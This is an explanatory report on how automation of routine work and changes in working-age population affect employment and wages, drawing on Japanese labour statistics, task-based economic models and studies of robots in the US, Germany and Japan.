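# Automation of Routine Work, Population Growth and Future Employment

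## Does the number of jobs depend on the number of people?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers used to do. It has happened on farms, in spinning mills and car plants, and in offices, where software took over much of the copying, sorting and adding that clerks did by hand. Economists call a task routine when its steps are explicit enough to write down as rules. Bookkeeping and repetitive assembly are the usual examples. Machines began doing such tasks early because programmers need written rules.

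The number of people who want work is still growing fast in much of Africa and South Asia, but not in rich countries. According to the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income states, the population aged 20 to 64 in its member countries has begun to fall and is projected to keep falling until 2060. People now worry both that machines will leave too little work and that there will be too few people to do it. When either worry is justified depends partly on how the number of jobs is related to the number of people.

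### The employment identity

The connection is one line of arithmetic:

employment = working-age population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

The working-age population is everyone old enough to work and, in some statistics, below an upper age limit. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and the participation rate is the labour force as a share of the working-age population. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. If 100 million people are of working age, participation is 62% and unemployment is 4%, then the labour force is 62 million and about 59.5 million people have jobs.

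Employment equals the adult population times the participation rate times the share of the labor force that has work. This is true by definition, whatever machines do, so it cannot by itself show that population growth causes employment growth. It does help compare their effects over time, because the two rates have ceilings and the population does not. A fall in unemployment from 4% to zero would raise employment by about 4%, and a rise in participation from 62% to 65% would raise it by about 5%, but each gain would happen only once. Population growth of 1% a year would raise employment by 28% in 25 years if both rates stayed the same. Changes in the rates, such as those in a recession, matter most over a few years, but over a generation of steady population growth they matter much less than the growth itself.

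Japan before the mid-1990s is a clear example of jobs growing with population. Between 1968 and 1995, its population aged 15 to 64 grew by 24% and the number of people that age with jobs grew by 26%, according to FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis compiles from OECD data. The share with jobs stayed between 66% and 70% through two oil shocks and the arrival of industrial robots in Japanese factories.

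Employment tends to keep pace with population because each additional person is both a worker and a customer. A million more residents need homes, meals, bus rides and dentists, and the firms that sell these things can hire staff from the same million. Firms take time to build premises and buy equipment, and in a slump they may not try, but given some years, capacity grows and wages and interest rates adjust. People also move to where the jobs are, which accounts for part of the correlation between population and jobs across regions.

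### The lump of labour

The "lump of labour" fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that any work done by a machine or a newcomer leaves less for everyone else. In an article carried in the Angry Bear blog post *LOMPIGHEID*, the Belgian economist Walter Van Trier follows the trade unionist Tom Walker in tracing the argument to a 1780 pamphlet on cotton machinery. Its probable author, the magistrate Dorning Rasbotham, was answering rioters. He reported their reasoning that if machines took over a quarter of the work, the workers who had done it would lose their jobs "or suffer in their wages", and replied that there was "not a precise limited quantity of labour". The name comes from an 1891 article by David Schloss on why workers disliked piecework. Schloss argued that no clear thinker would try to provide work for the unemployed by giving up steam ploughs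 for wooden ones and finally scratching the ground with bare fingers.

History has mostly been on Rasbotham's side. The St. Louis Fed's *Examining the “Lump of Labor” Fallacy Using a Simple Economic Model* (2020) opens its case with Elizabeth I, who in 1589 refused a patent for a knitting machine for fear of what it would do to knitters, and sets beside her the 72% of respondents to a 2017 Pew survey who worried that robots and computers would take over many human jobs. Mass permanent joblessness did not follow the knitting machine. The economist Richard Layard applied the same logic to population: one must never claim that more people cause unemployment "unless you can explain why output will not grow". (The passage appears, with hostile commentary, in Angry Bear's *If There Is Any Such Thing* (2017).)

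Layard's "unless" matters because even if the amount of work is not fixed, there may not be enough of it, or it may pay poorly. The rioters had complained about jobs or wages, and Rasbotham's reply addressed only jobs. An economy can keep everybody working if pay falls until employers are willing to hire them all, and the identity still holds at the lower wage.

Nothing in it guarantees that people stay in the labour force, either. In the earlier example of 100 million people, 2.48 million are looking for work. If a million of them give up, they leave the labour force and unemployment drops from 4% to 2.4%, even though nobody has found a job. A low unemployment rate after a wave of automation is therefore weak evidence on its own that the displaced workers found other work.

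Walker also objects that economists who cite long-run job growth against shorter working weeks forget that annual hours per worker were falling and governments were intervening while that growth happened. He complains, too, that writers since 1780 have attributed the fixed-lump theory to their opponents without showing that anyone held it. That complaint is fair, because weavers can expect to lose their own jobs to a loom without having a theory of the whole economy, and they may well be right.

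### Routine, low-paid, automatable

The kinds of jobs machines take matter as well as the number. People often treat routine work, low-paid work and work that machines can do as the same thing.

Cleaning is low-paid, and it has been hard to automate. The cleaner has to tell rubbish from belongings, reach behind the tap and avoid breaking the lamp, and could not write down the rules for any of it. Engineers can arrange a car plant around a robot, but hotel rooms vary, and each guest leaves them in a different state. Bookkeeping pays closer to the middle of the wage scale, but its rules are set out in textbooks, so software took over the posting and totalling decades ago.

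Artificial intelligence has again widened the range of tasks that can be automated. Systems that learn from examples do not need anyone to spell out the steps, so they can be applied to well-paid tasks such as drafting contracts and writing programs. The OECD now describes algorithms taking over "not only routine tasks but also complex and rewarding ones". Researchers estimate how much of an occupation's work AI systems could do or assist with, and call this AI exposure. High exposure does not necessarily lead to job losses, since assistance can make a worker more valuable.

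So "automation hits the low-paid first" is a poor general rule, and a country can be short of cleaners and carers while it has more clerks than it needs. Machines also take over tasks, and a job is made up of many tasks. A bookkeeper posts entries, but also chases late payers and explains the accounts to the owner. In Japan, the number of clerical workers, who do many routine tasks, has been on a rising trend since 2010 and was 14.19 million in 2024 (Statistics Bureau of Japan, 2025).

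### How many new jobs does a country need?

Now put the two trends together. Keep the 100 million people and their 59.5 million jobs, and suppose that automation removes 1.5% of jobs a year. (This rate is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measurement.) That is 0.89 million jobs. To hold participation and unemployment where they are, the economy has to replace those and also employ any growth in the population:

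new jobs needed = employment × (rate of job removal + rate of population growth)

If the working-age population grows 1% a year, the country needs about 1.49 million new jobs each year. It needs about 0.89 million if the population is flat and 0.30 million if it shrinks 1% a year. If the population shrinks 1.5% a year, the country needs no new jobs, because people leave the workforce as fast as machines remove jobs. Analysts use a monthly version of this calculation, without the automation term, to find break-even employment growth, which is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady.

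The shrinking country needs 0.30 million new jobs and the growing country 1.49 million only because the calculation treats people purely as workers and holds spending fixed while their number changes. Suppose instead that spending moves one for one with population. The shrinking country then loses customers too, so employers cut another 0.6 million jobs and the number of new jobs needed rises to 0.89 million. In the growing country, the extra customers create 0.6 million jobs without any further effort, which lowers the number needed to 0.89 million. Under that assumption, population growth has no effect on the number of new jobs needed, which is the same in all three countries.

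How much the number of jobs changes with population depends on which age groups shrink. Fewer births reduce the number of consumers at once but the number of workers only some twenty years later, whereas a retirement removes a worker and keeps the consumer. According to the Statistics Bureau of Japan, households of two or more people with a non-working head aged 60 or over spent 113.5% of their disposable income on consumption in 2024, drawing on savings for the difference. So a country whose total population is stable while its working-age population falls gets something close to the 0.30 million version for as long as pensions and savings last, unlike a country losing people at every age.

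The arithmetic leaves out two more things. First, the 1.5% counts only the work that automation removes from the task itself (the displacement effect), although automation also lowers production costs and so raises spending and hiring elsewhere (the productivity effect). Second, not every worker can fill every job, because skills and locations differ. In April 2025, one in four service firms in the euro area reported that a lack of labour was limiting them, and the OECD observes that jobs are going unfilled while other people lose theirs. Japan's population fell in 45 of its 47 prefectures in 2024 and rose only in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Current Population Estimates as of October 1, 2024*. A clerk who is made redundant in Akita, the prefecture losing people fastest, cannot easily fill a vacancy in Tokyo.

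### Japan since 1995

Japan's working-age population has been shrinking for longer than almost any other country's, and its record is the best available test of whether the number of jobs must fall too. The figures below come from the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *第75回 日本統計年鑑* (the 75th Japan Statistical Yearbook) and *Statistical Handbook of Japan 2025* (2025), and the split by age comes from FRED.

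| | 1995 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 125.57m | 123.80m | −1.4% |
| Population aged 15 to 64 | 86.91m | 73.65m | −15% |
| Population aged 15 and over | 105.10m | 109.95m | +4.6% |
| Participation rate (15 and over) | 63.4% | 63.3% | −0.1 points |
| Unemployment rate | 3.2% | 2.5% | −0.7 points |
| Employment, all ages | 64.57m | 67.81m | +5.0% |
| Employment, aged 15 to 64 | 60.18m | 58.51m | −2.8% |
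| Employment, aged 65 and over | 4.38m | 9.30m | +112% |

Employment in Japan rose by 5% while the population aged 15 to 64 fell by 15%. However, the population aged 15 and over, which Japan uses to calculate its participation rate, grew by 4.6%. Participation in that group was unchanged and unemployment fell slightly, so employment grew almost in line with population. Whether jobs appear to follow population therefore depends on the age range used. The identity works with any definition of working age, provided the participation rate and the count of workers use the same one.

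The number of people aged 65 and over in Japan doubled between 1995 and 2024, from about 18 million to 36 million. Older people work much less than younger ones. In 2009, 70.0% of people aged 15 to 64 had jobs, compared with 19.6% of those aged 65 and over, according to the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *労働力調査の結果を見る際のポイント No.12* (2010), a note on how ageing distorts the monthly job figures. Ageing alone should therefore have sharply reduced participation. If each of the two age groups had kept its 1995 employment rate, Japan would have had just under 60 million people in work in 2024, 8 million fewer than it actually had.

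Most of the 8 million came from people below 65, whose employment rate went from 69% to 79%. The employment rate of those over 65 moved much less, from about 24% to 26%, so the doubling of older workers mainly reflects the doubling of older people. (That average hides some real change, since the group itself has grown older. In 2023 the rates at 65 to 69, 70 to 74 and 75 and over were 52.0%, 34.0% and 11.4%, all records, as the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *高齢者の就業* reports.)

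The net gain in employment came entirely from women. In 1995, 26.1 million women had jobs and 50.0% were in the labour force, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *労働力人口、就業者数等*. By 2024 the figures were 30.8 million and 55.6%, while the number of men in work had fallen by 1.4 million. The number of people outside the labour force because they were keeping house fell from 16.6 million to 11.4 million.

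Comparing only the endpoints also hides a fall in employment between them. From 1997 to 2012 the population aged 15 to 64 fell by 7% and employment fell by 4%. From 2012 to 2024 that population fell by a further 8.5%, but employment rose by 8%. The population decline was faster in the second period, at about 0.7% a year against 0.5%, so it cannot explain why employment fell in the first and rose in the second. During the second period the state pension age was rising from 60 to 65, and employers had a legal duty to keep staff on up to 65. The OECD reports that the share of 55-to-64-year-olds in work rose by 10.5 points between 2014 and 2024, to 79.2%. The Statistics Bureau attributes much of the rise in women's participation to laws on combining work and childcare. The Bank of Japan also began a large monetary easing in April 2013. The national totals cannot separate the effects of these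 changes or isolate the effect of automation.

Spending held up, but it also shifted, because an older population buys different things, some of which take a lot of labour. The economist Nobuo Iizuka finds in *Changing Employment Structure of Japan* that medical, health care and welfare work added 1.63 million jobs between 2015 and 2025, more than any other industry, and that over half of them were in social insurance, welfare and care services.

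Real wages in Japan did not rise with the number of workers. The spring wage round helped nominal pay grow at its fastest rate in 33 years, but prices rose by 3.5% and real wages fell, according to *Economic and Labor Situation in Japan, June 2025* (2025) from JILAF, a Japanese labour foundation. Real wages were flat on the measure that includes imputed rent. Part of the rise in employment comes from more people each working less. Total hours worked have not risen much with the number of workers, according to *Seniors and Women Boost Japan’s Labor Force to Record High* on the news site Nippon.com, and 36.8% of employees in 2024 were non-regular staff such as part-timers and agency workers.

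Japan cannot easily keep adding workers by drawing more women and older people into the labour force, as it did after 2012, because participation has a ceiling. With employment rates among older workers already so high, the OECD projects almost no change in Japan's employment-to-population ratio between 2023 and 2060, a fall of 0.8%. The number of people in work should therefore track the population much more closely than it has since 2012.

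## How does automating a task change the demand for workers?

Workers gain from automation when the hiring that cheaper production brings outweighs the jobs that machines take, and lose when it doesn't. Economists once studied this with a single formula that calculated an economy's output from its capital (machines, buildings and software) and its labour. In the standard version, labour received a fixed share of income whatever the technology, so higher productivity always raised wages, according to *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). That could not explain why labour's share of income has fallen in rich countries since the 1980s, so economists turned to models in which firms decide, task by task, whether to use a worker or a machine.

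### Choosing between a worker and a machine

A car plant has to fit windscreens, weld panels, order parts and settle disputes with suppliers. The firm automates one of these tasks only if engineers can build a machine to do it and using the machine saves money.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace people in routine tasks but not in tasks whose rules nobody can state. This fits the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". Their examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Machines now do both, so the line between routine and nonroutine no longer marks the limit of what firms can automate.

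The saving matters however good the machine is. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, showed that firms adopt inventions that save labour but need more capital only in countries with high productivity, and that these countries then pull further ahead. Suppose a packing machine costs $40,000 a year and packs twice as much as one worker. At a wage of $30,000, packing the same amount by hand costs $60,000, so the firm buys the machine. At a wage of $8,000 it costs $16,000, and the firm keeps its packers. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, write the rule as an inequality:

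automate if W / A > P

Here W is the wage, A is a worker's output relative to the machine's (one half for the packer) and P is the cost of the machine. Anything that raises wages, including a shortage of workers, can therefore lead a firm to automate. Consistent with this, Acemoglu and Restrepo find more robots in countries that are ageing faster.

### From tasks to wages

Across the whole economy, the wage bill is the share of tasks that workers do, multiplied by the value of output. Dividing by the number of workers gives the wage:

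wage = Γ × Y / L

Γ is the share of tasks that workers do, Y is output and L is the number of workers. The formula holds exactly if firms spend a fixed fraction of their budget on each task. In that case Γ is also the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If firms spend more on some tasks than on others, Γ must be weighted by spending.

Automation lowers Γ because machines take over tasks (the displacement effect). It also raises Y because firms produce more cheaply, which increases the demand for workers in the tasks they still do (the productivity effect). Autor and colleagues give the example of legal research, in which a lawyer who can search the whole literature does better work, so an hour of the lawyer's time is worth more.

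New tasks can also appear that people do better than machines, such as building and maintaining the machines. These tasks raise Γ again, which economists call the reinstatement effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for workers. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Theorists also need new tasks because, without them, labour's share in Zeira's original model shrinks to zero in the long run, as Nakamura and Zeira (2018) acknowledge in *Automation and Unemployment*.

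### An example, and "so-so" automation

Suppose workers do 60% of tasks (Γ = 0.60), and firms then automate enough of them to lower Γ to 0.57 and raise output by 2%. The new wage is 0.57/0.60 × 1.02 = 0.969 of the old one, a fall of about 3.1%. Workers earn less even though they produce more, because their share has shrunk by 5% and output would have to grow by 5.3% to make up for that. If new tasks then raise Γ to 0.59 and output stays 2% above its original level, the wage ends about 0.3% above where it started.

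How much output rises depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers. If the economy's capital stock and workforce stay the same, output would rise by 2% only if the machines did the automated tasks for about half of what the workers cost. If the machines were only 20% cheaper, output would rise by about 0.5% and the wage would fall by 4.5%. For the wage not to fall, the machines would have to do the work for about a sixth of what the workers cost.

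Acemoglu and Restrepo call technology "so-so" if it replaces workers but saves little money. It is worse for workers than more productive automation because it displaces as many of them but adds little output to offset the lost jobs. Self-checkout tills may be an example, since customers do the scanning and the shop saves only a cashier's modest wage.

### The same automation with fewer workers

If the workforce also shrinks by 3.1%, with no new tasks and the same stock of capital, output falls from 102 to 100.2. This is a smaller percentage fall than the workforce's because machines do 43% of the tasks and there are as many machines as before. Each remaining worker has more capital to work with and produces about 1.4% more than with the full workforce, so the wage ends only about 1.8% below its starting point.

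| Case | Γ | Output | Workforce | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Automation | 0.57 | 102 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Automation and new tasks | 0.59 | 102 | 100 | 100.3 |
| Automation, smaller workforce, same capital | 0.57 | 100.2 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
| Automation, smaller workforce, capital 3.1% lower too | 0.57 | 98.8 | 96.9 | 96.9 |

A smaller workforce limits the fall in the wage only temporarily. With fewer people to work with them, the return on machines is about 1.8% lower than it otherwise would be, so firms invest less until capital is also 3.1% smaller than it would have been. Under constant returns to scale, output is then 3.1% smaller too, so output per worker is the same as with the larger workforce and the wage is again 3.1% below its starting level. If the workforce instead grows by 3.1% while capital stays the same, the wage at first falls by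 4.4%, but the extra loss disappears as investment catches up. In this model, the size of the workforce therefore has no lasting effect on the wage.

Automation itself also attracts investment, whatever happens to the population. In the example, with the full workforce, capital's income rises from 40 to almost 44, so the return on a typical machine rises by nearly 10%. If savers supply capital at the old rate of return, the capital stock grows by about 18% and the wage ends 3.9% above its starting point. The wage rises because firms automate only to cut costs, and competition makes them pass the savings on. When capital costs no more than it used to, the gain goes to workers. In Nakamura and Zeira's model, where firms can borrow at a constant world interest rate, automation that firms choose to adopt never lowers the wage. Automation can therefore lower the wage only while capital is scarce.

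Acemoglu (2025), in *2023 Klein Lecture—Capital and Wages*, agrees that more capital per worker raises wages if technology stays the same, but argues that plentiful capital leads firms to look for more tasks to automate. In one of his examples, machines start with a third of the tasks. When capital per worker rises by 28%, firms automate until machines do 43% of the tasks, and the wage falls by about 6%. Once machines do more than half of the tasks, more capital raises the wage. In a version with long-run growth, wages keep rising, but if the country starts to save more, they fall below the path they would otherwise have followed and then grow more slowly. These are theoretical possibilities, and Acemoglu leaves it to future research to estimate how strongly firms respond.

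A shrinking workforce raises capital per worker, as extra saving does, so it could also lead firms to automate more. A smaller population protects wages temporarily if technology stays the same, but it may not protect them at all if firms automate more in response.

### Where displaced workers end up

The formula gives one average wage, but automation replaces workers who have particular skills, and their prospects depend on what else they can do. In Autor and colleagues' model, each worker has one level of ability at routine tasks and another at nonroutine tasks, and chooses the kind that pays them more. Computers can do the routine work, so employers won't pay a person more for it than a computer costs.

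Suppose a clerk can process 20 invoices or handle 10 complaints an hour. At $1 an invoice and $1.50 a complaint, the clerk earns $20 an hour processing invoices. Software then lowers the price of processing an invoice to 70 cents, and the price of handling a complaint rises to $1.60. The clerk switches to complaints and earns $16 an hour. Another clerk, who is equally fast with invoices but can handle only 5 complaints an hour, is better off staying with invoices and earning $14. Both still have jobs, but the first has taken a 20% pay cut and the second a 30% cut, while people who were already handling complaints earn more.

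These clerks keep working because their pay can fall. If a minimum wage, a union contract or an employer's reluctance to cut pay keeps the wage at its old level, firms cut jobs instead. In the worked example, with the capital stock unchanged, they would employ about 7% fewer people. If the workforce also shrank by 7%, there would be enough jobs for the remaining workers at the old wage. If it shrank by only 3.1%, about 4% of the remaining workers would have no job.

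Some unemployment occurs even when pay is flexible, because finding a new job takes time. Nakamura and Zeira assume that displaced workers spend one period searching and then find work in another task, and they argue that unemployment from automation will fall towards zero. In their model, new tasks must appear faster than machines take over old ones for wages to stay high enough that firms buy every new machine. The number of tasks therefore grows, and each round of automation displaces a smaller fraction of the workforce. Automating two tasks displaces 2% of workers when there are 100 tasks, but only 1% when there are 200.

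This result depends on the assumptions that labour's share of income will never fall to zero and that everybody finds a job after one period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that most models compare the economy before and after a change and leave out the transition, when workers spend time unemployed, lack the skills employers want and face wages that adjust slowly.

Other displaced workers leave the labour force. Someone of 62 whose best offer is a job with a long commute and two-thirds of the old pay may prefer an early pension, and a younger person may stay at home with children or go back to college. Autor and colleagues exclude this by assuming that everybody works the same amount whatever the wage. In reality, a fall in the demand for workers can reduce participation with little change in pay or unemployment.

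### Can wages rise while the labour share falls?

In the United States the labour share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This fall does not by itself show that automation made workers poorer. The wage equals the labour share times output per worker (Γ × Y / L), so it rises whenever output per worker grows proportionally faster than the labour share falls.

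Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a lower labour share would raise wages in rich countries. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. When the labour share is above that level, people are doing tasks that capital could do more productively, and further automation raises output by a larger proportion than it reduces the labour share.

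They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in the United States and the eleven other industrialised countries they studied. For the United States, they estimate that the average wage rises by about 2.4% for each 1% fall in the labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, for example), and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, the labour share rose slightly after 1995, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6%.

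These effects look too large. In the worked example the labour share falls by 5%, so at the American rate the wage would rise by about 12% instead of falling by 3.1%. Output would have to rise by about 18% for that to happen. Automating 3% of tasks could raise output that much only if machines did them for less than 1% of what workers cost.

Autor and Kausik infer the gain from automation using the logarithm of capital per hour worked, and do not measure how much cheaper the machines are. The value of that logarithm depends on the unit of measurement. If capital is $200 per hour worked and the labour share is 60%, the main term of their formula gives a wage gain of about 2.2% for each 1% fall in the labour share. If the same capital is counted as 0.2 thousand dollars, the term gives a wage loss of about 2%. Their theorem holds, but whether rich countries are above or below the best labour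 share is still an open question.

Autor and Kausik limit their argument to cases where better technology or more capital lowers the labour share. They expect wages to fall too if the share falls because firms have gained the power to charge higher prices or hold down pay. Even when the average wage rises, pay can fall in some industries. A lower labour share also makes incomes more unequal, because a small part of the population owns most of the capital.

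## Which jobs did routine automation remove, and did total employment fall?

Rich countries lost a large share of their routine factory and clerical work between the 1970s and the 2010s, but total employment grew in most of them. Researchers still disagree about whether it would have grown faster without automation. In theory automation can raise or lower employment and pay, so economists have tried to measure its effects, first with computers and then with robots.

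### Computers and routine tasks

Autor and colleagues compared American industries and occupations that computerised at different speeds between 1960 and 1998. This approximates the ideal test, in which computers would become cheap in only one of two identical economies that do not trade with each other. They measured job content with the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a government handbook that rates what occupations require, and combined the ratings with census and survey records.

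From the 1970s, American workers did less routine work, both clerical and manual, and more work that involved analysis or dealing with people. The shift was largest in the industries that computerised fastest. It was too small to be statistically significant in the 1960s, before computers spread, and it sped up in each later decade. Rising education and the growing number of women in work explain little of the shift, because it also happened among workers with the same education and among men and women separately.

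Autor and colleagues estimate that changes in the tasks workers do account for 60% of the shift in employers' demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations that kept the same names, so counts of secretaries or machinists miss much of the effect of computers. The study measures only the mix of work, not the total number of jobs.

### The shrinking middle

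Many routine jobs pay middling wages, so their loss shifts employment towards the best-paid and worst-paid jobs. Economists call this job polarisation. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, found that service jobs such as cleaning, cooking and caring rose from 12.9% of the hours worked by Americans without a college education in 1980 to 19.8% in 2005.

Autor and Dorn then compared local areas. Places that started with more routine work adopted more computers, and more of their low-skilled workers moved into services. Pay in those service jobs also rose, although an influx of workers would normally push it down. They argue that computers made goods cheaper and that people spent part of the savings on services, because goods can't replace services such as haircuts.

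Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining job polarization*, found the same pattern across 16 Western European countries between 1993 and 2010. The share of total hours worked in nine middle-paid occupations fell by about 9 percentage points, while the share rose by almost 6 points in the best-paid occupations and almost 4 in the worst-paid. An earlier version, *Explaining Job Polarization* (2011), found that the automation of routine tasks was the most important cause, that the movement of work abroad mattered less, and that differences in how countries set wages explained little. It also found that changes in what people bought reduced the losses.

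Whether employment appears polarised depends partly on how researchers rank jobs. When jobs are ranked by education or prestige instead of pay, employment in Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom shifted towards higher-ranked jobs rather than towards both ends of the scale, although production workers and office clerks made up a smaller share of employment in all four countries. In the United States, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that growth in low-paid service jobs has stalled and that only highly paid employment is still gaining. Services may therefore absorb fewer displaced workers than they did before 2005.

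### What robots did to American towns

Robots are easier to count than software. There were 4.664 million industrial robots in use in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The count comes from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, which includes machines that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding and packing, and excludes single-purpose equipment such as lifts.

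Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones, which are areas within which people live and work. Nobody had counted robots by town, so they calculated how many each area was likely to have received:

predicted exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If car-makers add 20 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none, a town with 20% of its jobs in car plants has a predicted exposure of 4 robots per thousand workers, and a town with 5% has 1. If employment in the first town falls relative to the second, and nothing else explains the gap, robots are the likely cause.

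A car-maker might also buy robots because its sales are booming or because it is in trouble, and either would affect local jobs directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, which reflects advances in robot technology rather than the fortunes of American firms. They also checked that the most exposed areas were not already following different trends before 1990.

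*Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets* estimates that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. About six in ten adults had jobs, so one robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand adults. A drop of 0.2 points is 2 jobs per thousand adults. Dividing 2 by 0.6 gives the 3.3 jobs lost per robot that MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* reports.

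Within an exposed area, the loss was 6.6 jobs per robot, twice the national figure of 3.3. The national loss is smaller because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods. The local figure comes from comparing areas directly. Such comparisons cannot detect effects that are the same everywhere, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a model of trade between areas to estimate the national figure.

American firms added almost exactly one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. With about 130 million workers, that meant roughly 130,000 robots, which eliminated roughly 430,000 jobs. Over the same years, employment rose 21%, from 120 million to 146 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while the population aged 16 and over grew 19%. Robots therefore had a small effect on total national employment. The losses were far more visible in Detroit, Lansing and Saginaw, because car-makers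 owned 38% of the country's robots.

### Germany, Japan and the cross-country evidence

Germany uses more robots per worker than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, using social security records that follow individual workers. Each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs. The total was roughly 275,000 jobs, or almost a quarter of the fall in German manufacturing employment. Service firms, especially those that sell to other businesses, added enough jobs in the same areas to offset these losses.

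In Germany, the estimated effect of robots on total employment is close to zero: one more robot per thousand workers raises it by 0.07%, or about 0.7 jobs per robot. The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 3 jobs per robot to a gain of about 4, which rules out the local loss of 6.6 estimated for the United States but not a modest loss. Growth in services offset only the manufacturing jobs lost to robots, not those lost for other reasons. Weighted by size, German regions lost 16.9% of their full-time-equivalent manufacturing jobs over the period and gained only 3.7% in other sectors, so total full-time-equivalent employment fell by 2.9%.

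Results from Japan suggest the opposite. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) used changes in robot prices from 1978 to 2017. When welding robots became cheaper relative to assembly robots, car-makers, which do a lot of welding, had more reason to buy robots than electronics firms did. In areas whose industries used the robots that became cheaper, employment rose by about 2.2% for each additional robot per thousand workers.

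That is 22 jobs per robot, and it is hard to believe that the robots alone created them. Cheaper production may have won export orders for whole factories and their suppliers, but the industries that gained most from cheap robots may also have been growing for other reasons. The Japanese figures are also hard to compare with those of other countries because, as Dauth and colleagues point out, Japan changed its definition of a robot.

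Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other changes, they relied on some industries having more of the tasks that robots do well. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth and lowered prices, but did not significantly reduce total employment. In an earlier version, Graetz and Michaels found some evidence that low-skilled and middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

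| Study | Comparison | Years | Total jobs per additional robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US local areas | 1990–2007 | −6.6 |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | US as a whole, from a model | 1990–2007 | −3.3 |
| Dauth and colleagues | German local areas | 1994–2014 | +0.7 (about −3 to +4) |
| Adachi and colleagues | Japanese local areas | 1978–2017 | about +22 |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | 1993–2007 | No significant change |

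### Why the results differ

Robots look best for workers when firms are studied one at a time, because this leaves out jobs lost at rival firms. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) showed that French firms that bought robots went on to employ more people by taking business from rivals, which cut so many jobs that employment in the industry as a whole fell. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) found the same split in Spain, where firms with robots added about 10% to their workforce and firms without them cut jobs.

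Trade probably matters for a similar reason. If a German car plant wins orders from a French one, Germany gains jobs and France loses them, but only the gain appears in a study of German towns. Dauth and colleagues take account of the growth of trade with China and Eastern Europe, but not of business that German robot users won from competitors elsewhere in Western Europe.

Labour market institutions also differ between Germany and the United States. The German displacement effect in manufacturing was about half the size of the American one, and Dauth and colleagues found it mainly in areas with weaker unions. This suggests that strong unions led employers to retrain workers rather than dismiss them, although areas with strong unions may differ in other ways.

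Research has linked robots to job losses in Europe as well as America. A 2018 study of six European Union countries found that robots reduced employment but not wages, according to *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022). Robots are also not guaranteed to produce the gains in output that are supposed to create new jobs. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a systematic review, includes research by Fu and colleagues in which robots raised labour productivity in developed economies but had no significant effect in developing ones.

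### Did new jobs make up for the old ones?

In *Racing With or Against the Machine?*, Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn (2022) estimated how automation changed total employment in the European Union between 1999 and 2010. In the 2016 version, they estimated that machines replaced workers in 9.6 million jobs. Higher sales of cheaper products added 8.7 million jobs and spending of the extra income added 12.4 million, for a net gain of about 11.6 million.

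More than half of the gross gain depends on where the extra income goes. If it goes to shareholders who save it or spend it outside Europe, few of the 12.4 million jobs appear, and the net gain is much smaller. The calculation also relies on a model of how people spend, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of places. But it does count jobs that robot studies miss because those jobs are in other industries or regions.

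Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for new kinds of work by comparing the lists of job titles that the US Census Bureau has kept since 1940. Around 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician. This shows that the range of work is not fixed, but not that all these workers would otherwise be unemployed, since employers might have hired many of them for older kinds of work.

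They also sorted patents into those that help an occupation produce more, which raise demand for its workers and lead to new job titles, and those that automate its tasks, which reduce both. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980 it has been mostly professional work, with some low-paid services, so a clerk who loses a job is less likely to find a new one at a similar level. Over the past four decades, automation has also reduced demand for workers more strongly than before, while inventions that help workers produce more have not raised it more strongly to match.

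### Fewer entrants, more than layoffs

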